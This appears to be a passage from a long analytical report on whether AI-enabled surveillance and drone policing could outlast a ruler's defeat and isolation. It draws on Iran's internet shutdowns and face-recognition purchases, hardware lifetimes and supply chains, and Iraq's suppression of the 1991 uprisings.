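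Protests broke out across Iran on 28 December 2025, and the government shut down the internet for weeks. It had barely lifted the shutdown when the war began, two months after the protests started. Connectivity to the outside world then fell to 1 per cent of its normal level. Approved users stayed online, and the foreign minister gave the American network CBS a live interview over Zoom. During the earlier protests, people with special credentials had posted pro-government messages while most other Iranians could not reply. Some of these users had posed as members of the opposition.

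Most police surveillance can run on a domestic network. Iran's face-recognition systems compare camera images with identity photographs in state databases. Police can locate phones through mobile companies inside the country. Under rules from spring 2025, buildings with four or more units must have cameras, and police can access the video through central servers. None of this data has to cross a border, but losing the domestic data centres would interrupt much of the surveillance.

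Some punishments can also run on the network. The system sends automated warnings to people it identifies as breaking the dress code, and in 2025 the authorities announced that offenders would lose access to bank accounts, government offices and domestic flights. A ruler can therefore punish people without sending anyone to arrest them, a job no patrol robot can yet do. But this depends on working banks, since someone whose bank has stopped paying out has less to lose from a blocked account. These punishments also work better against one woman without a headscarf than against a crowd already in the street.

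The police also need the global internet to read what the regime's subjects post on foreign platforms. The regime needs it to spread propaganda abroad, and engineers need it to download updates and talk to foreign suppliers. The regime can meet many of these needs by keeping a small group of approved users online. But every open connection gives an enemy a possible way in, so the network becomes less isolated as the regime approves more officials and engineers.

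The shutdown was expensive even with the domestic network running. *From Coercion to Code* reports that online businesses lost heavily during the winter protests and that frustration was widespread. Banks and domestic shops can keep trading on a closed network, but a programmer can't work for clients in Germany, and an importer may lose touch with suppliers. As businesses lose income, the state collects less tax, and it may also find it harder to buy parts. A ruler may accept these losses for a few weeks, but a defeated ruler who is short of money might not be able to sustain them for a year.

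It is less clear whether the shutdown made Iranians easier or harder to watch. The state got more data from people who moved to domestic apps, but less from those who put their phones away and met in person. The police could also no longer learn much from public posts on foreign platforms, because few people could reach those platforms. The war makes the net effect even harder to judge. *From Coercion to Code* says the damage to Iran's monitoring systems is hard to verify, though it notes that the authorities stayed in power and kept control of the network.

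### What a ruler can prevent, and at what price

Iran's experience suggests that a ruler can protect urban police from a foreign cut-off almost completely, but this takes more than a decade of work, and businesses lose heavily whenever the ruler closes the network border. Drones that fly far beyond the mobile network need satellites, and a ruler who can't launch them has to rent a connection. Even a friendly supplier can be unreliable. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, reportedly ordered Starlink shut off during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022. *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, October 2026) reported that Ukraine could no longer count on the service. Renting from two suppliers in rival countries would be safer, though each drone would then need equipment for both networks.

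Testing for software locks is cheap by comparison. A ruler could buy a hundred drones, run them for six months with no outside connection, and order the rest only if they kept flying. This would miss a lock that takes effect after a year, or one that waits for a radio signal. Writing all the software domestically would remove more of the risk, but it takes many skilled programmers, and their mistakes could let hackers in as easily as a foreign company's.

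Break-ins are the hardest to prevent. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group compared patching the weaknesses to whack-a-mole. A ruler can limit the damage by keeping cameras away from the leadership, splitting the network into separate parts and giving fewer people access to each. But these measures also make it harder for the police to follow one person across a city, which was a major reason for connecting the cameras.

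A supplier can restore a withdrawn service within hours, but a ruler has to rebuild or replace drones that an enemy has destroyed. A victor with influence over the supplier could keep the service off until the ruler accepted the victor's terms, then let the police use it again. An opposition hoping to use the interruption might therefore have to act before the peace was signed.

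## Imported parts, and whether a ruler could make its own

A ruler whose networks are safe from outsiders may still need parts from abroad, and an embargo affects some parts much sooner than others. Drones use up batteries, propellers and motors, so a fleet needs a steady supply. Chips, cameras and trained AI models keep working for years after the last delivery, so the ruler needs a foreign seller for these only long enough to build up a stock.

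Advanced chips may be among the last things to run short for a ruler who already owns enough of them. Wyatt and other writers on supply chains still stress these chips because so few firms make them.

### How long the parts last

By DJI's figures, drone batteries would wear out first, after about 13 months of daily charging, followed by the motors of lightly used drones after two years. A ruler could stockpile parts in advance. Keeping the earlier example of 20,000 drones supplied for five years would take about 90,000 batteries, which together hold about as much energy as 225 electric car batteries. Most states could afford that. But lithium batteries lose capacity even in storage, especially in heat, so the ruler would have to keep replacing them, whereas a boxed motor should still work after ten years.

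In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke disputes the common claim that AI chips last three years at most. He traces it to a single anonymous source, whom a research firm had probably paid for an interview. He also cites a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began selling in 2020.

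The best long-run data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia chips. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical paper that uses Titan's records, counts a first failure in 4,220 of 19,319 chips, or about 22 per cent, over nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov and colleagues, 2020) puts the chips' total running time at more than 100,000 years. If the two papers cover roughly the same chips, about 4 per cent failed each year.

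Titan's operators had to rework the chips' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once, with help that an isolated ruler might lack. Cooling also affected how long the chips lasted. Even within the coolest part of the cabinets, more than 90 per cent of the best-placed chips survived six years, compared with little more than 60 per cent of the worst-placed. A ruler who cut back on cooling to save electricity would therefore lose chips faster.

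Newer chips run hotter and may fail more often. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, puts the failure rate at about 9 per cent a year, according to *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025). At that rate, about half of a ruler's chips would still work after seven years.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to an isolated ruler's situation in *DumpsterCluster*. They built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia AI chip released in 2018, with used processors, memory and network cards, and ran it for a year. One V100, five ordinary processors and two network cards failed, and another 50 faults needed only a reset. The researchers had tested the used chips first and removed unsuitable ones, so a ruler's unsorted stock might do somewhat worse.

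The ruler would still need some spare chips, because a job that runs on many chips can stop when one of them fails. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of errors on an American supercomputer, estimated that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cover failures. Spares are cheap if the ruler accepts old models. Cao and colleagues found V100s selling for about $60 each, down from $10,000 at launch. The 1,000 servers in the earlier power budget hold 8,000 AI chips. The same number of V100s would cost less than half a million dollars, but would do only about an eighth as much work as the H100s in those servers.

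There seems to be no good public count of how fast street cameras fail. Installers often expect them to last five to ten years. If the average is seven years, a ruler with 100,000 cameras would lose about 1,200 a month at first, though some would be repairable. Mahamad (2025) reports in *Iran Rapidly Expands Surveillance Camera Network Across Cities* that, in April 2025, the head of Tehran's city council said many street cameras that had gone offline with technical problems were working again. The city was also buying foreign cameras to complete the network.

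| Part | Working life | What remains after three years without deliveries or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Drone batteries, charged daily | about 13 months | almost none at full capacity |
| Drone motors, light use | about 2 years | few within the maker's limits |
| Street cameras | 7 years on average (assumed) | about 65% |
| AI chips | 9% fail each year | about 75% |
| Trained models | no wear | all |

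These lifetimes suggest that an isolated force would run short of drones first, while its cameras and servers kept identifying people for years. The ruler would still know who had been at a protest but would have fewer machines to send after them, and would need police to make up the difference. The return-to-people view predicts this shift, but it could take two or three years, much longer than a mutiny, which can take a week.

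### Who makes the parts

Most of these parts come from China. Chinese factories make roughly nine tenths of the world's strong rare-earth magnets, which go into the small electric motors that drones and robots use, and they make most of those motors. They also make the large majority of lithium-ion battery cells, and South Korea and Japan make much of the rest. The best-known exporters of surveillance cameras, Hikvision and Dahua, are Chinese, though many cameras contain image sensors from Sony in Japan.

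Advanced AI chips are the main exception. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. Cao and colleagues list TSMC as the maker of all four Nvidia generations they compare, from the V100 to the B200. TSMC buys its most advanced chip-printing machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only one that makes them. The fast memory beside each chip comes mostly from South Korea.

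Parts that civilians also use are harder to cut off. The cells and motors in drones are similar to those in electric scooters, power tools and toys, so a complete embargo would have to stop much ordinary trade. The quantities are also small. A month's batteries for 20,000 lightly used drones would weigh about a tonne and fit in a van. Large orders of AI chips are easier to notice, but one smuggled order would supply the ruler for years.

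### Three rulers

The table gives a rough timetable for the decline of a ruler who imports nearly everything. Stockpiles and smuggling would lengthen it. Sanctions seldom stop parts from arriving altogether, but they delay them and raise the price. The timetable is shorter if the war has already destroyed the warehouses or if the ruler used up the stockpile at the front.

A ruler with a protecting power could get new batteries within days. But the protector may be fighting its own war, want the same parts, or have decided that the ruler isn't worth saving. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power in Syria for years with Russian and Iranian help. Late in 2024, when both countries were busy elsewhere, his army collapsed in less than two weeks. His forces were human, so his fall isn't evidence about spare parts, but it shows how quickly a protector can become unavailable. A victor may also find it easier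 to bargain with the protector than with the ruler, by offering the protector something it wants more than a friendly regime.

A ruler whose country is a major producer of these parts has much less to fear from an embargo. China is the only country that makes motors, magnets, batteries and cameras all in very large numbers. It cannot yet match Taiwan's best chips, but it makes less advanced ones, which are good enough for most police work. To stop Chinese production, an enemy would have to damage or occupy the factories, and a war that went that far would threaten the regime more directly than a shortage of drones would. The factories also employ many workers, who could strike or stay home after a defeat.

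Most rulers are importers, with or without a protector. Iran is mainly an importer of surveillance equipment, though it builds its own drones.

### Iran's cameras and its Russian software

Iran buys its cameras mainly from China. Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025) lists Tiandy, Uniview, Hikvision and Dahua among the suppliers, each working through several representatives in Iran at once. Security agencies and city governments buy through commercial intermediaries because America or Europe has sanctioned many of the makers. The historian Emily Blout, writing for the Stimson Center, an American think-tank, cites a count of at least eight Chinese companies that provide sensitive surveillance equipment and software.

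Tehran was still far from self-sufficient in 2025, as its largest known order shows. Mahamad reports that the city government wanted to spend €400 million on cameras and other equipment from Tiandy, which the United States has sanctioned. The plan became public only when two city council members objected. The city had given the council no technical documents and no economic or security case for the purchase.

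Mahamad names three Iranian companies that work on face recognition, Shahab, Hoosh Kavan and Parstak, but they largely use Chinese systems. They could probably keep existing equipment running for some time, even if they could not replace it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, argues that both the imports and this local ability to install, connect and maintain the cameras matter.

A ruler can also add to its stock by taking over equipment that other people have paid for. Iranian shops and restaurants must install cameras that meet police standards to get a business licence, and the police then have access to the recordings. During the war of June 2025, members of the Basij militia entered homes and businesses to inspect private cameras, and forces reportedly took hard drives.

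*Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) uses leaked contracts to trace how Iran secretly bought FindFace, a face-recognition program made by the Russian company NtechLab. In August 2019 NtechLab authorised an Iranian start-up, Rasadco, to sell and install it. Kama, a company whose head belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, later took over from Rasadco and sold licences to other firms, at least one of which was a front for the state. The city of Mashhad and a university in Tehran also bought face-recognition software.

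The prices were low. In November 2020 one buyer paid about €80,000 for a version that could search recorded video for any of 100 million faces. A 2021 contract for live identification on 200 cameras cost about €180,000, or €900 a camera. Both licences have no time limit, so the software is part of Iran's stock. The European Union sanctioned NtechLab in 2023 and the United States in 2024, but by then Iran had owned the program for years. Iran would still depend on NtechLab if the program needed updates or had to check its licence with the company, but the contracts, as Abdelilah and Métézeau describe them, don't show whether either is the case.

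### The dispute over Iran's face recognition

Researchers disagree about how much Iran has used face recognition. Holistic Resilience, which studies surveillance in Iran, concluded in December 2025 that the official claims were mostly propaganda. It found scattered trials in places like metro stations and shopping centres, but no national system connecting them. When police enforced the dress code in Mashhad, Tehran, Shiraz and Isfahan that year, they identified people from number plates, vehicle ownership records, mobile phone data and the civil registry.

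Abdelilah and Métézeau, writing three months later, describe widespread use of a powerful system. An Iranian with close knowledge of the security industry told them that FindFace worked better than anything made in Iran, particularly on live video of moving people. NtechLab claims in its brochure that the program can find a face among 500 million in under a second. The researcher Nima Fatemi assumed that the authorities used FindFace against the protests of January 2026 but could not verify it. Blout takes a middle position, writing that experts dispute whether police used face recognition during the 2022 protests but that it has clearly spread since.

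The contracts prove that Iran bought the program, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it works. Some of the best images of it in use come from sales videos made in 2021. The contract for live video covered 200 cameras, while Tehran alone has tens of thousands. That fits the limited local trials that Holistic Resilience describes better than it fits a national system, so the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. However, the leak may not include every contract, and the version for recorded video needs no special cameras, so police can film a protest, search the footage a week later and arrest people when the streets are quiet.

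If Holistic Resilience is right about the methods, isolation would hurt Iran's surveillance less than its imports suggest. Computers can easily match number plates to phone registrations, and Iranians update the databases whenever they buy a car or a SIM card. Such matching can work on a large scale. Blout reports that in three months of 2023 the authorities said they had sent a million text messages to women seen driving without a headscarf. They confiscated 2,000 cars. Sending the messages took few imported parts, though people still had to confiscate the cars.

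The messages did not restore obedience. Blout reports that women went without the headscarf in unprecedented numbers, and that the authorities hesitated to make mass arrests for fear of another uprising.

### Running the same task on old chips

A stock of chips becomes more useful if better software can do the same work with less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens in training. They described a model's capability as

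C = k log F + b

where F is the number of operations used to train it, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. From three generations of Meta's Llama models they estimated k at 0.168, and they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computing needed to reach a fixed capability therefore shrinks each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The uncertainty is very large. Depending on which Llama generation supplies k, the yearly gain could be anything from none to fiftyfold.

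Other work suggests slower progress, at least on a small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published training methods and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data raised efficiency twelvefold over the six years, and better methods raised it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these gains amount to a little under twofold a year.

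Evidence from the AI company Anthropic suggests that algorithms have improved quickly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), includes a curve showing that the company's models have become better at predicting text. Yet most of the models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had assumed, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power an important foundation. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

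All of these figures concern training, but a police force mostly runs models that somebody else has trained. *The Price of Progress* (2025) is more relevant to the ruler because it measured the price of running language models at a fixed level of performance. For models that anyone can download, and after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the price fell threefold each year, which the paper attributes to better algorithms. Image recognition seems to have improved at a similar pace. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) draws on research in which the computing needed for a fixed image-recognition task halved about every nine months. Tadepalli also warns that estimates of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten between sources.

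A ruler would need only a small part of these gains. If 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, software that becomes 10 per cent more efficient a year would make up for the loss. If efficiency tripled each year, work that fills 1,000 servers today would need about 110 in two years, when about 830 of the originals would still be running. The servers' electricity use would fall from 10 MW to just over 1 MW. Two years of such progress would also make up for the eightfold difference in computing power between an H100 and a $60 V100.

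This assumes that the ruler can get the new software and make it run. Getting it may be easy, since a downloaded model fits on a small disk. Running it on old chips can take skilled work. Cao and colleagues wrote their own program to spread a large language model over many V100s, because the model was too big to fit on one V100 and standard programs suit newer chips better. With the large model, their cluster emitted about 40 times as much carbon per unit of text as new chips did, mostly because it used so much more electricity. With a small model, it emitted only about four times as much. A ruler running old chips on diesel would have to choose small models.

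A ruler who had to train new models at home would gain less from algorithmic improvements. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many such improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Few isolated rulers could afford large training runs.

The security task may also get harder. Protesters learn to cover their faces, leave their phones at home or use better encryption. Foreign hackers would have better AI too, so the ruler might need to use more computing power for defence every year. And no software can recover a face that an old camera recorded as a few grey dots, so the cameras may become the limit instead of the servers.

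Even so, the trend weakens any peace terms that rely on limiting a beaten ruler's chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) raises this worry about AI treaties in general, because as algorithms improve, collections of chips too small for inspectors to monitor may become dangerous. Police surveillance takes far less computing than the systems such treaties aim to control, so a limit that stopped a ruler from building advanced AI could leave the cameras and their software untouched.

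### Why making chips stays hard

Better software lets a ruler use older chips but does little to help make them. A modern chip factory costs many billions of dollars and takes years to build. It needs extremely pure chemicals and gases, machines from a handful of foreign firms, and engineers from those firms to keep the machines working. Even the V100 was made with a process that only a few companies have ever mastered.

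The chips that steer a drone or run a simple camera are much easier to make, and many more countries can produce something like them. But a ruler would seldom have reason to, because the chips cost a few dollars each, keep for years in a dry room, and are small enough that a suitcase holds thousands. Stockpiling them before a war is cheaper than building a factory, as long as the ruler expects the war and correctly estimates how many are needed.

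### Factories in which robots build robots

Forethought describes a future in which weapons factories need no human workers. Such factories would free the ruler from foreign sellers and from workers who could strike. In the earlier stock model, output is a fixed number of machines a month, so a badly damaged force may take years to recover. But if robots do the mining, refining and assembly, production could grow with the number of robots. The fleet then grows as long as robots build, on average, more than one replacement each before they break. At a 2 per cent monthly loss rate, each robot would have to build more than one robot every 50 months on average.

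A fleet that doubled every year could lose nine tenths of its robots in a war and regain its old size in three years and four months. On this argument, losing hardware would disarm the ruler only if the enemy destroyed nearly everything or stayed to prevent the recovery.

The factory would not have to make every part. In 1980 a NASA study considered a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. The factory was expected to make more than nine tenths of its parts from lunar material and to import light parts that were difficult to make, such as microchips, from Earth. A ruler could similarly stockpile foreign chips and make motors and batteries at home, and would then no longer need a steady supply of them from abroad. If each drone needs a few grams of chips, the chips for a million drones would weigh a few tonnes.

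Every other step has to work without outside help, and one missing part can stop the line. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the tasks that AI cannot do limit total progress, however cheap the automated ones become. Making robots is probably similar. A factory that automates 95 per cent of the work still needs people for the rest, and they can refuse. It also needs lithium, copper and rare earths, and few countries have all three. Its own machines need spare parts, which are harder to make than drones. No country today makes everything its electronics industry uses, even with millions of workers. The humanoids that MERICS studied were a long way from replacing those workers.

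War makes the problem worse, because mines, refineries and power stations are large and cannot move, so an enemy who controls the sky can find them. A ruler who brings production home is safer from an embargo but has more to lose to bombing. Spare parts in a hundred small warehouses are much harder to destroy, and are probably the better protection for a ruler who expects to be cut off for two or three years. Robot factories would matter more if the isolation lasted longer, but the countries likely to build them first are the large producers, which already depend least on imports.

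## Iraq in 1991: which weapons survived defeat

Iraq lost thousands of tanks and guns in six weeks in early 1991, yet its ruler, Saddam Hussein, stayed in power for another twelve years. His army had invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991 and drove the army out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground offensive that ended on 28 February. Revolts then broke out across most of the country, and the government crushed them within about five weeks. Iraq's forces were human, but the case still helps show whether a heavy defeat removes the equipment a ruler needs at home.

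### What the war destroyed

GulfLINK, a U.S. Defense Department archive of documents on the war, holds an early tally of Iraqi losses. The tally is unofficial and comes from the 11 March 1991 issue of U.S. News & World Report.

| Equipment | Before the war | Destroyed or damaged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 4,230 | 4,000 | 95% |
| Artillery | 3,110 | 2,140 | 69% |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 2,870 | 1,856 | 65% |
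| Aircraft | 809 | 103 | 13% |
| Helicopters | 160 | 7 | 4% |

The tank figure probably covers only the forces in and around Kuwait, since Iraq as a whole had more, and the 160 helicopters are probably just the armed ones. Even so, the coalition destroyed the weapons its ground troops would have to fight and did little damage to the ones that later proved useful against rebels.

Shortly after the war ended, US Central Command, which ran it, estimated that Iraq had lost roughly 3,800 tanks. Later estimates are lower. American agencies had already disagreed during the bombing. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA's Iraqi Damage Estimate Is Lower* reported that the CIA thought air attacks had destroyed 10 to 15 per cent of the tanks and artillery in Kuwait, while the Pentagon estimated 35 per cent.

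The CIA later used aerial photographs to study 12 Iraqi divisions with 2,665 tanks. It found that aircraft had destroyed 1,135 of the tanks, or 43 per cent, before the ground war began, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. That may still be too many, because the CIA counted every tank that never left its position as destroyed, including any that had broken down. The study also leaves out the ground war, so it doesn't directly contradict the early tally. The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned, treats the number of tanks destroyed as disputable.

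Some of the tanks that Iraq lost were undamaged. According to GAO, American army specialists examined 163 tanks that the Iraqis had left behind. Iraqi soldiers had abandoned 78 of these intact or blown them up themselves. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, only 28 of them from the air. The specialists examined whatever tanks they could find, so the sample may be unrepresentative, but it suggests that Iraq lost some working tanks because their crews abandoned them, and that it might have kept some of these if they had needed no crew.

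The losses also fell unevenly. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, had better pay and newer weapons than the regular army, and many of its officers came from Saddam's home town of Tikrit. According to GAO, three Guard divisions lost 13, 23 and 30 per cent of their tanks before the ground war, while nine regular divisions lost 48 per cent on average. About half of the Guard's tanks seem to have escaped the war.

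On 28 January, less than two weeks into the bombing, Eisenstadt (1991) wrote in *Iraq's Republican Guard* that the Guard had about eight divisions and 150,000 men. Five divisions were in southern Iraq and Kuwait, and three were near Baghdad. He warned that the three near Baghdad might avoid ground combat altogether and so save the regime even if Iraq lost.

MERIP's *Why the Uprisings Failed* (1992) goes further, arguing that the defeat rid Saddam of the most troublesome part of his army. About half of Iraq's units were in or near Kuwait. Many were full of conscripts he distrusted, and these took the worst of the bombing. The more loyal half guarded Baghdad, Tikrit and the north. This account fits the endurance view well.

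### The power grid

Iraq's national grid failed within the first week of the bombing, according to Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016), a blog history. Griffith, an American air force officer who later studied attacks on power systems, estimates that generating capacity fell from 9,500 MW to under 300 MW. This took 215 sorties, about 1 per cent of those American aircraft flew in the war. The grid was a shared point of failure, and it collapsed even though analysts judged only 57 per cent of the electrical targets with final damage reports to be fully destroyed, according to GAO.

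The bombing's planners had hoped to paralyse the leadership in Baghdad and perhaps demoralise the public. Gellman (1991) reported in the Washington Post article *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* that Pentagon officials more readily acknowledged after the war how badly the bombing had hurt Iraq's economy and civilians.

Griffith saw some of the results himself while Iraq held him prisoner in Baghdad from 22 January to 4 March. Most of the places he saw had no electricity, but two intelligence buildings did. At military intelligence headquarters, the lights, heating and kitchen worked every time his captors took him there over two weeks. At the other, guards took him down to his cell in a lift, and they switched on a generator outside as needed.

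Civilians had no such protection. Griffith cites an estimate that the loss of electricity indirectly caused 70,000 deaths. CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991), based on interviews with mothers across the country, found that young children were dying at several times the pre-war rate. Sanctions and the fighting after the war must have contributed to the increase.

Electricity came back slowly. An Iraqi engineer expected the capital to wait at least a year for a full supply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year*. By June 1991 Iraq could generate perhaps a fifth to a quarter of its pre-war capacity. This covered a larger share of pre-war peak demand, because the country had built nearly twice the capacity it needed at peak times. Engineers restored much of the rest over the next year or two, often with parts from wrecked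 plants.

The government therefore crushed the uprisings while most of the grid was still not working. But tanks and helicopters run on fuel, which an army can store, so their survival is weak evidence about machines that have to recharge. The hypothetical force of cameras, drones and servers described earlier needs about 11 MW, less than a twentieth of 300 MW. Iraq may have had enough electricity left for such a force, but would have struggled to deliver it, because the bombing had also cut the grid's transmission capacity to a quarter of its pre-war level.

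### Two revolts, one after the other

The revolt began in the defeated army. On 28 February, soldiers retreating from Kuwait reached the southern towns of Zubayr and Abu al-Khasib. An officer quoted by MERIP described abandoning the tanks to escape air attacks and walking 100 kilometres, hungry and exhausted. In Zubayr the soldiers shot at Saddam's posters, then attacked the ruling party's building and the security headquarters. By the early hours of 1 March the revolt had reached Basra, the largest city in the south, where an officer led tanks against the mayor's office and almost all the soldiers joined in.

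Najaf and Nasiriyya revolted on 4 March and Karbala on 7 March. Kurdish towns in the north began to revolt on 5 March. One army division there surrendered without firing a bullet, and more than 50,000 soldiers left their units without a fight. Tens of thousands of Kurdish militiamen on the government's payroll changed sides. Kirkuk, a major oil city, fell on 20 March. At the height of the revolts, the government had lost control of 14 of Iraq's 18 provinces.

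Defection on this scale would have brought down many rulers, but Saddam still had Baghdad and the Guard, and he did not have to use the Guard everywhere at once. Bengio (1992), in *Baghdad Between Shi'a and Kurds*, argues that the government knew it couldn't handle both revolts together. It attacked the south first, because the rebels there were closer to Baghdad and looked easier to beat. By mid-March it had largely won there. It then turned north, retaking Kirkuk by 29 March and Suleimaniya, the last important Kurdish city, on 3 April. On 5 April it announced that it had crushed the revolts completely.

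A ruler should need more force to survive simultaneous revolts, but Saddam managed with less by fighting them one at a time. This worked only because the rebels gave him time. The soldiers in Basra had tanks but no plan to advance on Baghdad. When an officer sent to crush the revolt there raised a white flag and tried to join it, the rebels humiliated him and threw him out.

There was little unrest in Baghdad. MERIP mainly blames the opposition parties, which had no organisation in the capital, and adds that the regime had concentrated its security forces there and moved almost a million residents out before the war. News was also scarce, and one leftist said it took five days to be sure that Basra had rebelled. The blackout probably contributed to the shortage of news, and if so, it may have helped the government more than the rebels.

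Human Rights Watch's *Endless Torment* (1992) describes how the loyal forces fired indiscriminately into residential areas, executed young men in streets and hospitals, and used helicopters to attack civilians fleeing the cities. Tens of thousands of civilians died. According to a later Human Rights Watch account, troops also set up checkpoints and went from house to house in the southern cities, looking particularly for Shia soldiers and deserters. The government claimed 15,105 arrests.

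### The ceasefire and the helicopters

On 3 March, two days after the uprising began in Basra, generals from both sides met at Safwan, near the Kuwaiti border, to agree the terms of the ceasefire. The coalition banned Iraq from flying fixed-wing aircraft. An Iraqi general asked to keep using helicopters, saying that officials needed them because the bombing had destroyed so many bridges. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, agreed without instructions from Washington and allowed armed helicopters too. Iraqi government forces began using them against the rebels almost immediately.

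Most accounts say that Schwarzkopf gave Iraq permission to fly helicopters. Bengio says instead that the terms banned them and that Iraq broke the ban by claiming a civilian purpose. Either way, the coalition controlled the sky and let the helicopters fly.

The ban on flying aeroplanes shows that a victor can neutralise weapons without destroying them. According to GAO, Iraq had 724 fixed-wing aircraft before the war. The coalition destroyed 290, another 121 escaped to Iran, and 313 remained intact in Iraq. The early tally therefore missed many aircraft losses, though it may have exaggerated tank losses. The 313 survivors were of little use for policing as long as the coalition would shoot down any that flew. Around 150 helicopters, by contrast, were undamaged and permitted to fly.

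The helicopters' importance is harder to judge. The rebels had few weapons that could hit them, and helicopters can reach a revolt faster than tanks can, especially when the bridges are down. Bengio considers them crucial and thinks the permission to fly them also had a political effect. It suggested that the United States wanted the regime to win, which reportedly discouraged senior officers from joining the revolt. If that's right, banning the helicopters might also have deprived Saddam of some of his human forces. But he would still have had the Guard's tanks and artillery, and most of the rebels had only light weapons, so a ban might have prolonged the fighting without changing who won.

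The coalition also kept weapons from the rebels. MERIP cites a rebel colonel who said that American troops refused to let them use captured Iraqi arms dumps across the river from Nasiriyya. So the coalition's decisions about surviving equipment helped Saddam twice within a few weeks. The Americans do not seem to have meant to save Saddam personally. They feared that Iran would gain from a Shia victory and that Iraq might break up.

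### The Kurdish north

The outcome was different in the Kurdish north, where the coalition intervened. As the army advanced, more than a tenth of Iraq's population fled the country, most of them Kurds. Human Rights Watch reports that Iran took in 1.4 million people and Turkey 450,000. The sight of so many refugees in the mountains, and Turkey's reluctance to let them in, pushed the coalition to act. On 16 April President George H. W. Bush announced a security zone near the Turkish border, under American, British and French troops. He ordered the Iraqi army to leave it and banned Iraqi aircraft, including helicopters, from flying north of the 36th parallel.

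In October 1991 the army pulled back to a fortified line, leaving Kurdish rebels in control of about a tenth of Iraq and some three million people. The government then blockaded the area. The units that had retaken the Kurdish cities in the spring had not mutinied. They still had tanks and were close enough to shell towns near the line. Saddam had a loyal force and working equipment, but he no longer found it worthwhile to use them to hold the region.

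The ban on aircraft north of the 36th parallel can't fully explain the army's withdrawal, because the army gave up Suleimaniya, which is south of that line. In August 1992 the United States, Britain and France also banned Iraqi aircraft from the far south, but the government kept control there until 2003 and drained the marshes where rebels and deserters were hiding. Ground troops could evidently control the south without air support.

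The Kurds had several advantages that the southern rebels lacked. Their guerrillas, the *peshmerga*, had decades of experience and knew the mountains. They had also captured many of the army's weapons in March. Foreign troops protected part of the region for the first few months, and coalition aircraft based in Turkey continued to patrol overhead after the troops left in July. Foreign relief workers and 500 lightly armed United Nations guards would have witnessed any attack. Saddam may also have expected the blockade to bring the Kurds back under his control more easily than occupying hostile cities would.

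There are too many differences to say how much each one contributed. Air cover plausibly worked because there was an armed force on the ground for it to protect. The arrangement was fragile. The coalition's agreement with Turkey had to be renewed regularly, and in June 1992 many Kurds expected an attack if it lapsed. In August 1996 Iraqi tanks briefly took Erbil after one Kurdish party invited them in to help fight another. A victor who wants to stop a ruler from using surviving weapons may have to keep doing so for years, and needs partners who stay united.

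### If the units had been machines

Replacing the Republican Guard with machines would probably have changed little, because the Guard obeyed anyway. The machines might even have done worse, since they would have had to recharge in a country with almost no working grid, and today's models couldn't have carried out the searches and arrests.

Replacing the conscripts with robots would have made a much bigger difference. Robots would not have retreated from Kuwait to Zubayr hungry and furious, as the conscripts did, and robot garrisons in the north would not have surrendered or handed their weapons to the rebels. People might still have risen, since the Kurds had their own guerrillas and civilians everywhere had reasons to hate the regime. But the rebels would have had to defeat the garrisons instead of recruiting them. The coalition destroyed much of the army in Kuwait, yet the greatest danger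 to Saddam came from the soldiers who survived. This is some of the best historical support for the endurance view, although it assumes that enough machines at home would have been in working order.

The coalition would also have found it harder to ground the ruler's aircraft if they had been small police drones. Radar can usually detect a military helicopter, and a fighter can shoot it down, but a patrol at high altitude would have little chance of spotting a small drone between two apartment blocks. To stop such drones, the coalition might have needed inspectors in the cities, or control over a satellite link or software that the drones relied on.

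Automated forces might have weakened faster than Saddam's army did, however. The army declined steadily under the embargo the United Nations imposed in August 1990, but with smuggled and salvaged parts it kept enough tanks and helicopters running to hold most of the country until the American invasion of 2003. Tanks can be stored for years and still run after repairs, while a drone fleet in daily use needs new batteries after about a year. A ruler who relied on drones might have crushed the revolts in March 1991 and run short of working machines by 1993, when most of the rebels would already have been dead, in prison or abroad.

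## Iran in 2026: security forces that kept working under bombing

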